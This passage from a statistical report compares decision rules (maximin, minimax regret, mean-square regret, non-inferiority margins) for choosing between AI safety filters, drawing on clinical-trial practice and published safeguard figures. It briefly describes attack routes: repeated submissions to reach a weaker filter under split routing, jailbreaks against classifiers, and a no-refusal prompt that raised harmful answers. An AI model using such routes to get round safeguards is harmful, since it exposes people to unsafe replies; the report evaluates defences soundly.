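Under maximin the organisation always keeps A, even if B passes all 500 cases. Any rule that sometimes deploys B has some chance of deploying it when it is worse, so its worst case is above 8%. The organisation therefore gives up a gain of 4 points in one state to avoid an extra 0.2 points in another. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2024) attributes this criticism to Savage and Manski, who showed that maximin can be so pessimistic that the decision maker never adopts the new option.

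Maximin is no more useful if the organisation knows neither rate. Guggenberger and colleagues explain that the possible states then include one in which both options always produce the worst possible outcome. Every rule does equally badly in that state, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one rule to another.

Maximin protects an absolute level of safety. Regret can be zero even if both systems fail often, as long as the organisation picks the one that fails less. But an organisation that has promised to stay below some failure rate can make that a condition for deploying either system, and then use another criterion to choose between those that meet it.

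### How a third option can reverse the choice

Regret compares each system with the best one available, so adding a system can change the regret of the others. Suppose an organisation must choose a filter without knowing which of two attack methods will become common, and each filter's failure rate depends on the method.

| Filter | Failure rate, first method | Failure rate, second method | Maximum regret, A and B only | Maximum regret, all three |
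|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 8% | 2 | 6 |
| B | 7% | 6% | 3 | 4 |
| C | 16% | 2% | – | 12 |

The organisation chooses A when only A and B are available. If C is also available, the organisation chooses B, although nothing about A or B has changed and it does not want C. This happens because C would do very well against the second method, which makes A's 8% look much worse by comparison. A would win a separate comparison with either B or C, but it loses when the organisation compares all three.

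This is menu dependence, which many people consider irrational. If C is a serious option, a defender of minimax regret could reasonably reply that its existence changes how much the organisation gives up by choosing A. But an unused filter doesn't make the people exposed to A's failures any worse off, and an organisation could influence the result by adding a specialised filter to the list. Bayesian choice and maximin avoid this problem because they score each system without reference to the others.

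A reversal cannot occur with exactly two systems, because removing one leaves nothing to choose between. Allowing the organisation to divide requests between the two does not cause a reversal either, because a mixture never has a lower failure rate than the better system in any state and so leaves the regret of both unchanged.

The problem can return when there is a third candidate, an older version to restore, or several settings of the same filter. If every system is tested on the same number of cases and the list of states treats them all alike, the symmetry argument still leads to deploying the system with the fewest failures, and removing a losing system cannot change that choice. Reversals become possible when some systems have been tested more than others, or when the organisation makes different assumptions about them, as in the filter example.

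### Risk aversion over samples

The remaining premise is that a rule's average result over possible samples is enough to judge it. Bayesians object to averaging over data that never occurred. Another objection is that the average hides how much results vary from one sample to another. Kitagawa and colleagues give the example of a treatment with 100 successes and 99 failures. Under the empirical success rule, everyone receives the treatment, but nobody would if one of the successes had been a failure.

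They propose averaging the square of regret instead. For this purpose the regret in one sample is the gap multiplied by the share of people who receive the worse option, and mean-square regret is

(average regret)² + variance of regret over samples.

A decision maker who minimises expected squared regret will often divide requests between the two systems. Suppose B is safer with probability P, the safety gap is the same size whichever system is safer, and B receives a share w of requests. Ordinary expected regret is proportional to P(1 − w) + (1 − P)w. This is linear in w, so the best share is 0 or 1 unless P is exactly one-half. Expected squared regret is proportional to P(1 − w)² + (1 − P)w², which is smallest when w = P.

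Kitagawa and colleagues show that, for normally distributed data, the largest mean-square regret is smallest when

share for B = exp(2.46z) / (1 + exp(2.46z)),

where z is B's lead in standard errors. The 2.46 is twice 1.23, because the hardest pair of mirror-image states for this criterion has gaps of 1.23 standard errors. With 100 successes and 99 failures, 54% of people receive the treatment, and 46% do if one success becomes a failure. In the running example z is 1.24, so B gets about 95% of requests. The 95% should not be read as the probability that B is safer, because it depends on the two-state prior used to derive the rule. Under a flat prior for the gap, that probability is about 89%.

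Splitting reduces the chance of a very bad result but makes the average worse. If the true failure rates are 8% and 6%, an organisation using the empirical success rule has an 11% chance of incurring 2,000 avoidable failures over 100,000 unsafe requests and otherwise incurs none, for an average of about 215. If it splits requests by the formula, the chance of more than 1,900 avoidable failures is below 1%, but the average rises to about 310. These figures are original calculations. An organisation that makes one such choice might sensibly accept about 100 extra failures on average to reduce that risk. An organisation that releases a new version every few weeks would find this harder to justify, because good and bad luck will tend to even out over many choices.

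The significance test still performs poorly under mean-square regret. Kitagawa and colleagues calculate that an organisation using the test needs about 12 times as much data to match the splitting rule's worst-case mean-square regret, while one using the empirical success rule needs nearly 40% more.

### When an organisation can split its deployment

A company that hosts both systems can route some requests to each if it is willing to maintain both and its users can tolerate the difference between them. This also lets it keep collecting data on both. It cannot divide requests this way when it releases a model's weights for anyone to download, or when a contract requires a particular safeguard for every user.

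Splitting is also risky when failures come from deliberate attacks. If a random 5% of requests go to the weaker filter, an attacker who submits the same request 14 times has about an even chance of reaching it. Assigning each account to one filter helps, but attackers can open more accounts. The calculations above assume that harm is proportional to each system's share of requests, which is false if attackers can seek out the weaker one.

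If a split is impossible, using the 95% as the probability of deploying B for everyone would not reduce the risk, because all requests would still go to one system. With all-or-nothing deployment, mean-square regret is the squared gap times the probability of error, and the mirror-image argument again leads to the empirical success rule. Risk aversion over samples is thus a reason to abandon that rule only if the organisation can use both systems at once. Manski gives a separate reason for splitting, which applies when even unlimited data would not show which option is better.

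### Caring about a quantile instead of the average

An organisation might care less about the average reply than about the bad ones, and so compare systems by, for example, the safety score that only 5% of replies fall below. As an earlier section reported, every rule has the same maximum regret under such a criterion when the number of cases for each system is fixed. In a paper revised in January 2026, Guggenberger and colleagues also studied the case where the decision maker already knows the incumbent's quantile, and found that minimax regret gives no reason to use the data there either.

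Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. If the organisation knows that A's 5% score is above 0.5, the only minimax-regret rule is to keep A whatever the test result for B. If A's 5% score is 0.7, for example, the regret from keeping A is at most 0.3, because B's score cannot exceed 1, while under any rule that sometimes deploys B, regret can reach 0.7. If A's 5% score is below 0.5, always deploying B is a minimax-regret rule, and if it is exactly 0.5, every rule is.

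Regret can be so large because a quantile can jump when the outcomes barely change. Suppose A scores 0 on 4.9% of replies and 1 on the rest, so its 5% score is 1, while B always scores 0. If the test leads the organisation to deploy B by mistake 1% of the time, zeros make up about 5.9% of all outcomes, counting across tests and replies together. The 5% score then falls from 1 to 0, although the average score falls by only about 0.01. A better test makes the mistake rarer, but there is always a state in which A's share of zeros is close enough to 5% that even the rarer mistake lowers the 5% score to 0.

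This result depends heavily on extreme states. Guggenberger and colleagues simulated a test of 30 cases in 18,564 states and compared the empirical success rule with rules that ignore the data. When the incumbent's scores followed a smooth distribution, the empirical success rule did at least as well in most states in all but one comparison, although its advantage was often negligible.

When every rule has the same maximum regret, one suggestion is to use the rule that is best for average outcomes. An organisation worried about bad replies could do this and still take them into account by choosing in advance a score below which a reply counts as a failure, then comparing how often each system's replies score below it. The problem is then again one of comparing failure rates, for which test data are useful, but the answer may depend on the score chosen.

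## What a minimum meaningful difference is, and what it is not

The criteria in the previous section rank decision rules by how much an organisation loses when it uses them, but they do not show whether a loss is large enough to matter. For that, the organisation needs the minimum meaningful difference, δ, the smallest gap between the two systems that would matter to the people affected by the choice. Whether B's 2-point lead in the running example matters depends on how many people A's extra unsafe replies would reach and what would happen to them, which the organisation cannot learn by running more test cases.

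### Origins in medicine

The idea comes from clinical research, where it is usually called the minimal clinically important difference. Trials had begun to use quality-of-life questionnaires, and doctors did not know how to interpret a small change in a score. Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt (1989), in *Measurement of health status*, compared changes in patients' scores with their own overall ratings of how much they had changed. In three studies of people with chronic heart or lung disease, the smallest important change averaged about 0.5 per question on a seven-point scale. Guyatt, in *Interpreting treatment effects in randomised trials*, later put a moderate change at about 1.0.

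Under the 1989 definition, quoted in a BMJ blog post, patients must perceive the difference as beneficial, and it must be large enough to require a change in their treatment "in the absence of troublesome side effects and excessive cost". That last condition separates the value of an improvement from the side effects and expense of obtaining it.

The definition does not transfer directly to AI safety. Patients can feel whether they have improved, but the person harmed by an unsafe reply has often never used either system. Someone else has to judge for them, as medical researchers already accept for patients who cannot decide for themselves.

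The 0.5 also describes a change in one patient's score, whereas a failure rate describes a whole population of requests. If the rate falls from 8% to 6%, nobody experiences that fall individually. On balance, two more requests in every hundred get a safe reply, and the rest turn out as before. Averages can mislead in medicine too. If half the patients in a trial improve by 0.5 per question and the others don't improve, the average improvement is 0.25, which is below the threshold even though half the patients noticed a benefit.

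### Ways of choosing the number

*DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018) describes seven methods for choosing the difference a trial is designed to detect. It distinguishes an important difference from a realistic one. Pilot studies and reviews of earlier evidence can help investigators judge what is realistic. For example, a small patch might be unable to improve a filter by more than half a point, but that doesn't affect whether half a point matters.

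Cook and colleagues favour two methods for finding out what is important. The first is to anchor the outcome to something people understand, as Jaeschke and colleagues did with patients' ratings. An AI developer could trace a sample of unsafe replies to their consequences and ask how many such cases would justify replacing a system. The second is to ask patients, doctors or other experts directly, through interviews, surveys or panels.

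They advise against the distribution method, which uses the statistical spread of the measurements. A common version sets the important difference just above the measurement error. In *The minimal detectable change cannot reliably replace the minimal important difference*, Turner, Schünemann and colleagues compared the two quantities for two quality-of-life questionnaires and two physician-rated disease indices, and reached the conclusion in the title. Under this method, an organisation with noisier tests could also dismiss larger harms as unimportant.

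The guidance recommends standardised effect sizes, which divide the difference by the standard deviation of the outcome, only as a last resort. Health economists instead compare benefits with costs, which leads to the break-even difference discussed below.

Cook and colleagues say that the difference should be important to at least one group with a stake in the result, and that investigators should justify it for every outcome except death and other serious harms. They report that investigators in many trials appear to have chosen it for convenience or to suit the budget.

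### Two published thresholds

A 1993 trial of drugs for high blood pressure measured the share of patients who reached a target pressure. The investigators treated 15 percentage points as the smallest clinically important difference. Manski and Tetenov quote a sentence from the trial report that describes this number as "specified in the study design" but doesn't explain why the investigators chose it.

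The other example concerns an ointment to prevent wound infection after minor surgery. Sedgwick (2014), in *Clinical significance versus statistical significance*, reports that the ointment reduced infections by 4.4 points compared with a placebo (p = 0.010). The smallest effect of clinical interest was 5 points, so the researchers concluded that the reduction was statistically but not clinically significant. Sedgwick considers this conclusion justified.

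That conclusion seems premature. If the p-value is two-sided, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 1 point to about 8 (calculated for this report), so the true effect could easily exceed 5 points. The researchers had shown only that their estimate fell slightly short of the threshold, not that the effect was unimportant.

If the gap between two options is too small to matter, a decision maker loses little by choosing either, and might as well choose the one that did better. Refusing the ointment because its estimated benefit is below 5 points treats switching as if it were as bad as losing 5 points of benefit. An organisation that set δ at 3 points and kept A because B did better by only 2 points would make the same mistake, unless replacing A really was as bad as a 3-point rise in the failure rate.

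### The difference a test can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when a difference of a stated size exists. The minimum detectable difference is the gap at which power reaches a chosen level, usually 80% or 90%. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power it is

(1.645 + 0.842) × σ ≈ 2.5σ,

where σ is the standard error of the difference. In the running example this is about 4 points with 500 cases per system, and about 1.3 points with 5,000 (original calculations). The harm done by an unsafe reply is the same in both tests, so δ should be the same too.

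Investigators who have already fixed their budget can easily reason backwards, working out which difference their sample can detect and then describing it as the difference they care about. Cook and colleagues point out that halving the target difference quadruples the required sample size, so investigators are strongly tempted to choose a large difference.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence margins

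Sometimes an organisation wants B because it is cheaper or faster, and will accept it as long as it is not much less safe. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, set out a test for this situation. In terms of failure rates, the organisation chooses a margin M and deploys B if

(B's observed failure rate − A's) + 1.645σ < M.

This is a non-inferiority test. An equivalence test applies the same reasoning in both directions, so the systems pass only if the data rule out a difference larger than M either way.

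The margin offsets the protection that an ordinary significance test gives the incumbent. When M equals 1.645σ, the rule is to deploy B if it is ahead. The rule favours A if M is smaller and B if M is larger. Suppose M is 3 points and A again fails on 40 of 500 requests. B then qualifies if it fails on 40 or fewer, which is almost the empirical success rule.

With ten times as much data, the same margin favours B heavily. If A fails on 400 of 5,000 requests, B can fail on up to 502 and still pass as "non-inferior", although it is then clearly less safe than A, by more than three standard errors.

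More data can therefore increase regret. If A's true failure rate is 8%, the maximum regret of this rule is about 0.3 points with 500 cases per system and 1.3 points with 5,000, and it approaches 3 points as the test grows. At similar failure rates, the empirical success rule's maximum regret with 5,000 cases would be about 0.1 points. (These figures are original calculations.) Regret here counts only failures, so the extra regret is worth accepting only if B has another advantage that makes up for a failure rate up to 3 points higher.

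The danger grows with repeated replacements. If each new version only has to be non-inferior to the last, three successive versions, each 2 percentage points worse than the one before, could take the failure rate from 8% to 14%. Comparing every candidate with one fixed reference system prevents this.

Hong and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the field to choose a margin below which differences have no practical importance. A margin chosen this way could equal δ, the size at which a difference starts to matter. But the margin is the amount of safety an organisation is willing to give up, and that might reasonably be less than δ, or nothing if B has no other advantage.

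### The indifference zone

Ranking and selection is the branch of statistics about picking the best of several options. Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, proposed that an experimenter specify the smallest difference worth detecting and a desired probability of ranking the options correctly when they differ by at least that much. The sample size follows from these two numbers. Statisticians later called the range of smaller differences the indifference zone, because the experimenter does not mind which option is picked when the difference is that small.

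For two systems tested on n cases each, with failure rates near p, the empirical success rule chooses correctly with 95% probability at a gap of δ if

n ≈ 2p(1 − p) × (1.645/δ)².

Fabian (1962), in *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means*, showed that when the aim is to pick the single best option, Bechhofer's guarantee can be strengthened without making a correct decision less likely. With two systems, if the gap is below δ, either choice is within δ of the best, and if the gap is larger, the organisation chooses correctly at least 95% of the time. So whatever the true rates are, it has at least a 95% chance of choosing a system within δ of the better one.

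This is the closest of these quantities to the minimum meaningful difference, and the same number can often serve as both. δ does not determine the probability, so the organisation still has to choose it.

### The break-even difference

A safer system may cost more to run. The break-even difference is the gap at which the value of its extra safety equals its extra cost:

break-even difference = extra cost / (number of unsafe requests × cost of one failure).

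Suppose B costs $20,000 a year more than A, the organisation receives 100,000 unsafe requests a year, and it values the harm from each unsafe reply at $10. The break-even difference is then 2 points, which is B's observed lead. If the price of computing halves, the break-even difference falls to 1 point, although each unsafe reply does as much harm as before.

If B is cheaper than A, the break-even difference is negative, so B is worth deploying even if it is slightly less safe. The size of this difference is a natural non-inferiority margin. The switching cost c in the earlier discussion of significance tests was also a break-even difference, expressed directly in points of failure rate.

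### Three tests for one percentage point

Saying that "1 percentage point matters" can lead to tests of very different sizes. The table compares three such tests when failure rates are near 50%, where sampling error is greatest. The sample sizes in the first and last rows, and the 0.34, come from Manski and Tetenov. The other figures are original calculations using the normal approximation.

| Aim of the test | Rule | Cases per system | Error if B is 1 point safer | Error if A is 1 point safer | Maximum regret (points) |
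|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% power at a gap of 1 point | 5% test | 30,912 | 20% | below 0.01% | 0.34 |
| Choose correctly with 95% probability at gaps of 1 point or more | Empirical success | about 13,500 | 5% | 5% | 0.10 |
| Maximum regret of 1 point | Empirical success | 145 | 43% | 43% | 1.0 |

With 30,912 cases per system, the organisation is almost certain not to replace A with a system that is 1 point worse. In exchange, it accepts a one-in-five chance of rejecting a system that is 1 point better. The second design uses fewer than half as many cases, yet its maximum regret is less than a third as large, because it does not guard mainly against wrongly replacing A.

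The 145-case test described earlier may be enough for an organisation that wants only to limit its average losses. An organisation that wants to promise publicly that it will almost certainly install the safer system whenever the difference is at least 1 point needs the second design instead.

Lower failure rates reduce all three sample sizes but hardly change the ratio between the first two. With rates near 7%, as in the running example, the first test needs about 8,000 cases per system and the second about 3,500 (original calculations).

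### Why power does not limit regret

Manski and Tetenov show that high power does not ensure low regret. Their example is a test with 80% power at a gap of 10 points, which requires 309 cases per system. When B is 10 points safer, the 5% rule wrongly keeps A 20% of the time, so regret is 10 × 0.20, or 2 points. But the test's maximum regret is 3.4 points.

The maximum regret occurs at a smaller gap, where the test misses the difference much more often. If B is about 5.9 points safer, the organisation keeps A about 57% of the time, so the regret is 5.9 × 0.57, or 3.4 points (the location of this maximum is an original calculation). The power calculation fixes the error probability at only one gap, and that probability is higher at smaller gaps.

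Raising power to 90% takes 427 cases per system. This halves regret at the 10-point gap, from 2 points to 1, but maximum regret falls only to 2.9 points. Switching to the empirical success rule lowers maximum regret far more, to about 0.7 points with the original 309 cases (an original calculation).

If the investigators chose a target difference of 10 points because they believe smaller gaps do not matter, they can consistently treat mistakes at a 6-point gap as harmless. But a 6-point gap means 6,000 more unsafe replies per 100,000 unsafe requests, and an organisation that would regret those replies has set its target difference too high.

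### Margins in current AI evaluations

Two 2026 papers on running language models faster use margins of 3 percentage points to decide whether safety has changed. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, which process each piece of text with a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. Running even fewer experts saves time. But when one model did this with a prompt telling it not to refuse, the share of harmful requests it answered rose by 18.4 percentage points. The paper's remedy is to run all the usual experts at the start of each reply.

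They call a change equivalent to zero if its 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and +3 points. On 889 new requests, they also tested whether their remedy was non-inferior to the original model, with a 3-point margin. The remedy passed on two models and failed on a third, where harmful replies rose by 2.6 points.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that they set their equivalence margin of 3 points after the first two models had run. They do not relate the margin to any amount of harm when they describe their statistics. It is slightly larger than the noise they measured, which was a change of up to 2.75 points when they reran an unchanged model. If they chose 3 points because of this noise, they used the distribution method that the medical guidance rejects.

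A change can count as equivalent to zero even when its interval excludes zero. In one of their results, scored by a second automated judge, harmful replies across three models rose by 1.5 points with the remedy. The 90% interval, from 0.2 to 2.8, lies within the 3-point margin but entirely above zero. How much a 3-point rise matters also depends on the starting rate. One of the models they tested answered only 1.3% of plainly worded harmful requests, so a rise of 3 points would more than triple its rate.

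*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests a method in which a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. The paper uses a 3-point equivalence margin, but its account of the method gives no reason for that number. Kadadekar estimates that the smallest difference a single comparison could detect is 7.4 to 8.3 points, more than twice the margin. One comparison listed as equivalent has an observed difference of 2.7 points on a set of 120 prompts. By this report's calculation, a difference that close to the margin would need more than 8,000 paired cases to pass a standard equivalence test, and that pair of models had 4,006 across all tasks. Most outputs were identical with and without drafting, which is better evidence that drafting did not affect safety. In the main experiment, an automated classifier changed its safety label for only 10 of 2,859 pairs.

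Kadadekar adds a limit on Cohen's h, a standardised effect size for two rates p and q:

h = 2 arcsin √p − 2 arcsin √q.

The paper requires h to be below 0.1 and describes 0.2 as the conventional floor for a trivial effect. When failures are rare, these limits allow large relative increases. A rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3.6% has an h of about 0.1, and a rise from 2% to 5.7% has an h of about 0.2 (original calculations). If the failures were unsafe replies, few people would call the second rise trivial, because such replies would become almost three times as likely.

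Software can also supply a margin by default. The tool described in NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs* blocks a new model if its score falls significantly and by more than 5 points, and issues a warning if the fall is significant but smaller. Under this default, a significant rise in the failure rate from 8% to 12.9% would trigger only a warning. The guide suggests 1 point for cases "where 1 percentage point matters", but doesn't explain how to recognise them. The tool does treat the detectable difference separately from the threshold, and returns "inconclusive" when there are too few data for the threshold chosen.

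## Setting the tolerance for a difference in safety

An organisation that has chosen δ, the smallest gap that would matter to the people affected, must also choose ε, the average loss it will tolerate from its decision rule. Manski and Tetenov suggest using one number for both. The organisation then has one less judgement to make, but it may end up with a small test and a real chance of losing several times δ.

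### The case for setting ε equal to δ

Manski and Tetenov suggest setting ε equal to δ as one possible way to choose the tolerance, and Tetenov calls it "a possibility" in lecture slides from 2017. Every rule meets the tolerance when the gap between the systems is no more than ε. An organisation that sets ε at δ therefore accepts any choice between systems whose gap is too small to matter, as it should.

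This reasoning covers only gaps up to δ, but larger gaps determine how many test cases the organisation needs. If it collects just enough data to bring maximum regret down to δ, as in the earlier 145-case example, regret is highest at a gap of 4.4δ, where the organisation has a 23% chance of deploying the worse system. Treating every gap below δ as harmless would therefore not reduce the number of test cases needed.

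In that state the organisation loses nothing if it picks the better system and 4.4δ if it picks the worse one. Its loss is δ only on average over many repetitions.

A defender of ε = δ could reply that this average is the right measure. If every failure does the same harm, a 23% chance of losing 4.4δ is as bad on average as a certain loss of δ, which the organisation has said it would barely mind. The reply is weaker when the organisation is making a single large choice, because it might then prefer to use mean-square regret.

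But if every failure does the same harm, it is hard to treat δ as a true threshold. A gap of 0.9δ does nine-tenths as much harm as a gap of δ, so it can hardly be negligible if a gap of δ matters. Sometimes there is a real threshold, for example when a support team can handle only a certain number of extra incidents a month. The organisation should then care about the probability of crossing that threshold, which an average loss does not measure. Setting ε equal to δ therefore makes most sense if δ is a small amount of harm rather than a threshold.

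### Three tolerances compared

An organisation that finds these odds too risky can set ε to a fraction of δ. Setting it to a quarter of δ, for example, requires 16 times as many cases as setting it to δ. The organisation can instead cap the probability of deploying a system that is worse by δ or more, as in the indifference-zone designs described earlier. The table compares the three policies when any pair of failure rates is possible. The 145 comes from Manski and Tetenov, and the other figures are original calculations using the normal approximation.

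| Policy | Cases per system if δ is 1 point | Maximum regret | Error probability at a gap of δ | At 2δ | At 4.4δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = δ | 145 | δ | 43% | 37% | 23% |
| ε = δ/4 | about 2,300 | δ/4 | 25% | 9% | 0.1% |
| At most a 5% chance of losing δ or more | about 13,500 | about δ/10 | 5% | 0.05% | practically zero |

One reason to choose a tolerance close to a quarter of δ is that regret peaks at a gap of exactly δ when ε is about 0.23δ. With a larger tolerance, the peak is at a gap that clearly matters. With a smaller one, the peak is at a gap below δ, so the organisation is collecting data to reduce regret that it regards as harmless.

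The 5% cap requires about 94 times as much data as setting ε = δ. If the organisation can accept a 20% chance of such a mistake, it needs about 24 times as much.

If an organisation can't run enough test cases to meet its tolerance and can't postpone the choice, it should still deploy whichever of two equally tested systems did better.

### From deployment volume to δ

For a system with many users, δ can be much smaller than any difference a single user would notice. The organisation can calculate it from the total harm it considers important:

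δ = H / (N × h),

where H is the smallest amount of harm per month that matters, N is the number of relevant requests per month, and h is the average harm from one failure.

Suppose the organisation receives 2 million relevant requests a month and decides that 1,000 extra failures a month is the smallest increase that matters. If it measures harm in failures, h is 1 and δ is 1,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.05 percentage points. Someone who sends ten relevant requests a month would see one extra failure about every 17 years. Individual users could not detect this difference, even though it adds up to 1,000 more unsafe replies a month across all users.

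The table gives the cases needed per system (original calculations using the normal approximation).

| Policy | Any pair of failure rates | Both rates at most 8% |
|---|---|---|
| ε = δ | 58,000 | 17,000 |
| ε = δ/4 | 920,000 | 270,000 |
| At most a 5% chance of losing δ or more | 5.4 million | 1.6 million |

Knowing that both rates are at most 8% reduces the number of test cases required by about 70%, and testing both systems on the same cases reduces it further. If the two systems disagree on 6% of requests, about 7,000 cases are enough for ε = δ and about 110,000 for ε = δ/4.

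Even with 58,000 cases, the organisation could have a 23% chance of deploying a system that produces 4,400 more failures a month than the alternative. With the running example's 500 cases per system, if neither system's failure rate exceeds 8%, maximum regret is about 0.28 percentage points, or an average of 5,600 avoidable failures a month, which is more than five times the tolerance.

The organisation also has to say what period H covers. If H is 1,000 failures over the six months the system will be in service, δ falls to about 0.008 points and the test needs 36 times as many cases.

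The term h accounts for the severity of failures. Suppose staff trace a sample of unsafe replies and find that one in 100 leads to serious harm. If ten cases of serious harm a month is the smallest number that matters, the limit is again 1,000 failures a month. If one in ten unsafe replies led to serious harm, the limit would be 100 failures a month, δ would be a tenth as large, and the test would need 100 times as many test cases.

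The organisation can check the result against the cost of testing. Under the cost formula given earlier, 58,000 cases per system is the right test size if the chosen system will be used for a month and one failure costs as much as about 116 test cases, or if it will be used for six months and one failure costs as much as about 19 (original calculations). An organisation that would not pay that much to prevent a failure has set H too low.

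This check matters most for large deployments. With H fixed, ten times the traffic requires 100 times as many test cases, but the cost formula gives only about 4.6 times as many. A fixed limit on total harm can therefore require more testing than the harm it prevents would justify.

### The melanoma trial

Manski and Tetenov's reanalysis of MSLT-II, the melanoma trial described earlier, uses a tolerance of about a sixth of δ. The investigators had planned for an 83% chance of detecting a 5-point difference (δ) in three-year survival. *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* takes 5 points as a meaningful loss and 17% as an acceptable chance of incurring it. Multiplying the two gives a tolerance of 0.85 points. The trial could have met it with 244 patients per option instead of about 970.

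With a tolerance of 5 points, fewer than ten patients per option would have been enough (an original calculation). Surgeons seem very unlikely to change their practice after such a small trial, which suggests that ε = δ is too lax when δ is a large and serious loss.

With 244 patients per option, the standard error can be as large as 5 points. If one option is 5 points better, the empirical success rule then leads doctors to choose the worse one up to 16% of the time, close to the 17% the investigators accepted. But the investigators accepted that risk only for failing to adopt a better treatment. Under their significance test, doctors would almost never adopt a treatment that was 5 points worse, whereas under the empirical success rule they would do so up to 16% of the time.

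The investigators' design has a regret of 0.85 points at a gap of exactly 5 points, but its maximum regret is higher. At a gap of about 2.8 points, doctors who relied on the test would have a regret of about 1.8 points, counting survival alone (an original calculation). The smaller trial with the empirical success rule would therefore have had less than half the maximum regret of the larger trial with a significance test.

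In the reanalysis, chronic swelling after surgery counts as one-fifth as bad as dying within three years. Surgery is therefore the better option only if it raises the three-year survival rate by more than one-fifth of the share of surgical patients who develop swelling. If a quarter of them developed it, surgery would have to raise survival by more than 5 percentage points. The one-fifth weight is based on a study that asked patients how bad the swelling was.

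### Safety, refusals and cost on one scale

A safeguard also refuses some harmless requests and costs money to run. An organisation can express both as an equivalent number of unsafe replies by deciding how many wrongful refusals, and how much money, would be as bad as one unsafe reply.

Suppose the service in the example also receives 100 million harmless requests a month. A refuses 0.3% of them and B refuses 0.6%, and B costs $50,000 more a month to run. The organisation judges one unsafe reply to be as bad as ten wrongful refusals or a loss of $10. If the true failure rates are 8% for A and 6% for B, the monthly totals are as follows.

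| | A | B | B's advantage, in unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 160,000 | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 300,000 | 600,000 | −30,000 |
| Running cost | $100,000 | $150,000 | −5,000 |
| Total | | | 5,000 |

B is better overall by the equivalent of 5,000 unsafe replies, five times the smallest difference that matters. If the organisation had judged an unsafe reply to be only as bad as eight refusals, A would be better by 2,500. Someone who knew the results could therefore choose a plausible weight to favour either system, which is a strong reason to set the weights before the test.

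Refusals also affect the design of the test. Harmless requests outnumber unsafe ones by 50 to 1, so a small error in the estimated refusal rate means a large error in the number of refusals. This is the larger source of uncertainty, and a test made up entirely of unsafe requests would miss it. The organisation would measure the combined difference most precisely by using about 57% of its test cases for harmless requests. For a maximum regret equivalent to 1,000 unsafe replies, it needs about 80,000 cases per system in total, compared with 15,000 if it counted only unsafe replies. These figures are original calculations using the rates in the example.

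### A safeguard with published figures

The AI developer Anthropic has published most of the figures needed for such a comparison. Its constitutional classifiers are models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. These classifiers also increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

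A difference can matter even when a test is too small to establish it. Anthropic's original announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the increase in refusals as not statistically significant, but that increase would mean 7,600 more refusals on 2 million harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later named the refusal rate and computing cost as limits on the system's practical use.

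Cunningham and colleagues compare four later versions. The last-generation version has separate classifiers for requests and replies. The exchange classifier reads each reply together with the request. In the two-stage version, a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger one. The production version replaces that first classifier with a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

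| Version | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The two-stage version matches or beats the exchange classifier on every measure, so an organisation can choose between those two without a common scale. Choosing between the two-stage and production versions requires one, because the production version costs less but refuses more.

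Anthropic puts the production version's cost at about 1% of the model's own computing cost, and the two-stage version costs about eight times as much. If answering a million requests cost $10,000, the production version would save about $700 and refuse about 140 more requests. It would be the better choice if each extra refusal did less than $5 of harm. (This is an original calculation with an invented cost of answering requests. It treats every extra refusal as a mistake, although some may be correct.)

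The vulnerability counts hardly affect this choice. Even if the two versions were equally vulnerable, the production version would have had at most one of the six vulnerabilities about half the time (this report's calculation). The two versions also protected different models, so the comparison was not a paired test.

Anthropic faced the same kind of trade-off when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company initially blocked almost all biology requests because misuse could be catastrophic. In August it introduced a more precise classifier that cut the number of biology-related requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The company reported no matching figure for harmful requests that now get through, so outsiders cannot work out how many wrongful refusals it considers as bad as one dangerous reply. A diverted user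 still gets an answer from the weaker model, so a wrongful refusal of this kind should carry less weight than one that leaves the user with no answer.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a trade in the other direction, in which a new classifier blocked one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests. The company also proposed scoring jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily an attacker can use them, and how easy they are to find. An organisation could use such scores to set h if it also decided how much worse a high score is than a low one.

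### Who should choose δ, and when

A larger δ allows a smaller test. Tetenov mentions a suspicion that medical investigators often settle on a sample size first and then choose a minimum important difference to justify it. An organisation can avoid that suspicion by publishing δ, and its reasons for choosing it, before it collects any data.

Investigators cannot take the number from a pilot study either. According to *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, they should decide in advance which effect is "worth finding", using clinical judgement and patients' views.

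*The importance of clinical importance when determining the target difference* argues that a definitive trial should be large enough to detect a difference that matters to a relevant group, if that difference exists. The paper is a reply to Wong, one of the statisticians who would leave importance out of the calculation and plan trials around realistic differences alone.

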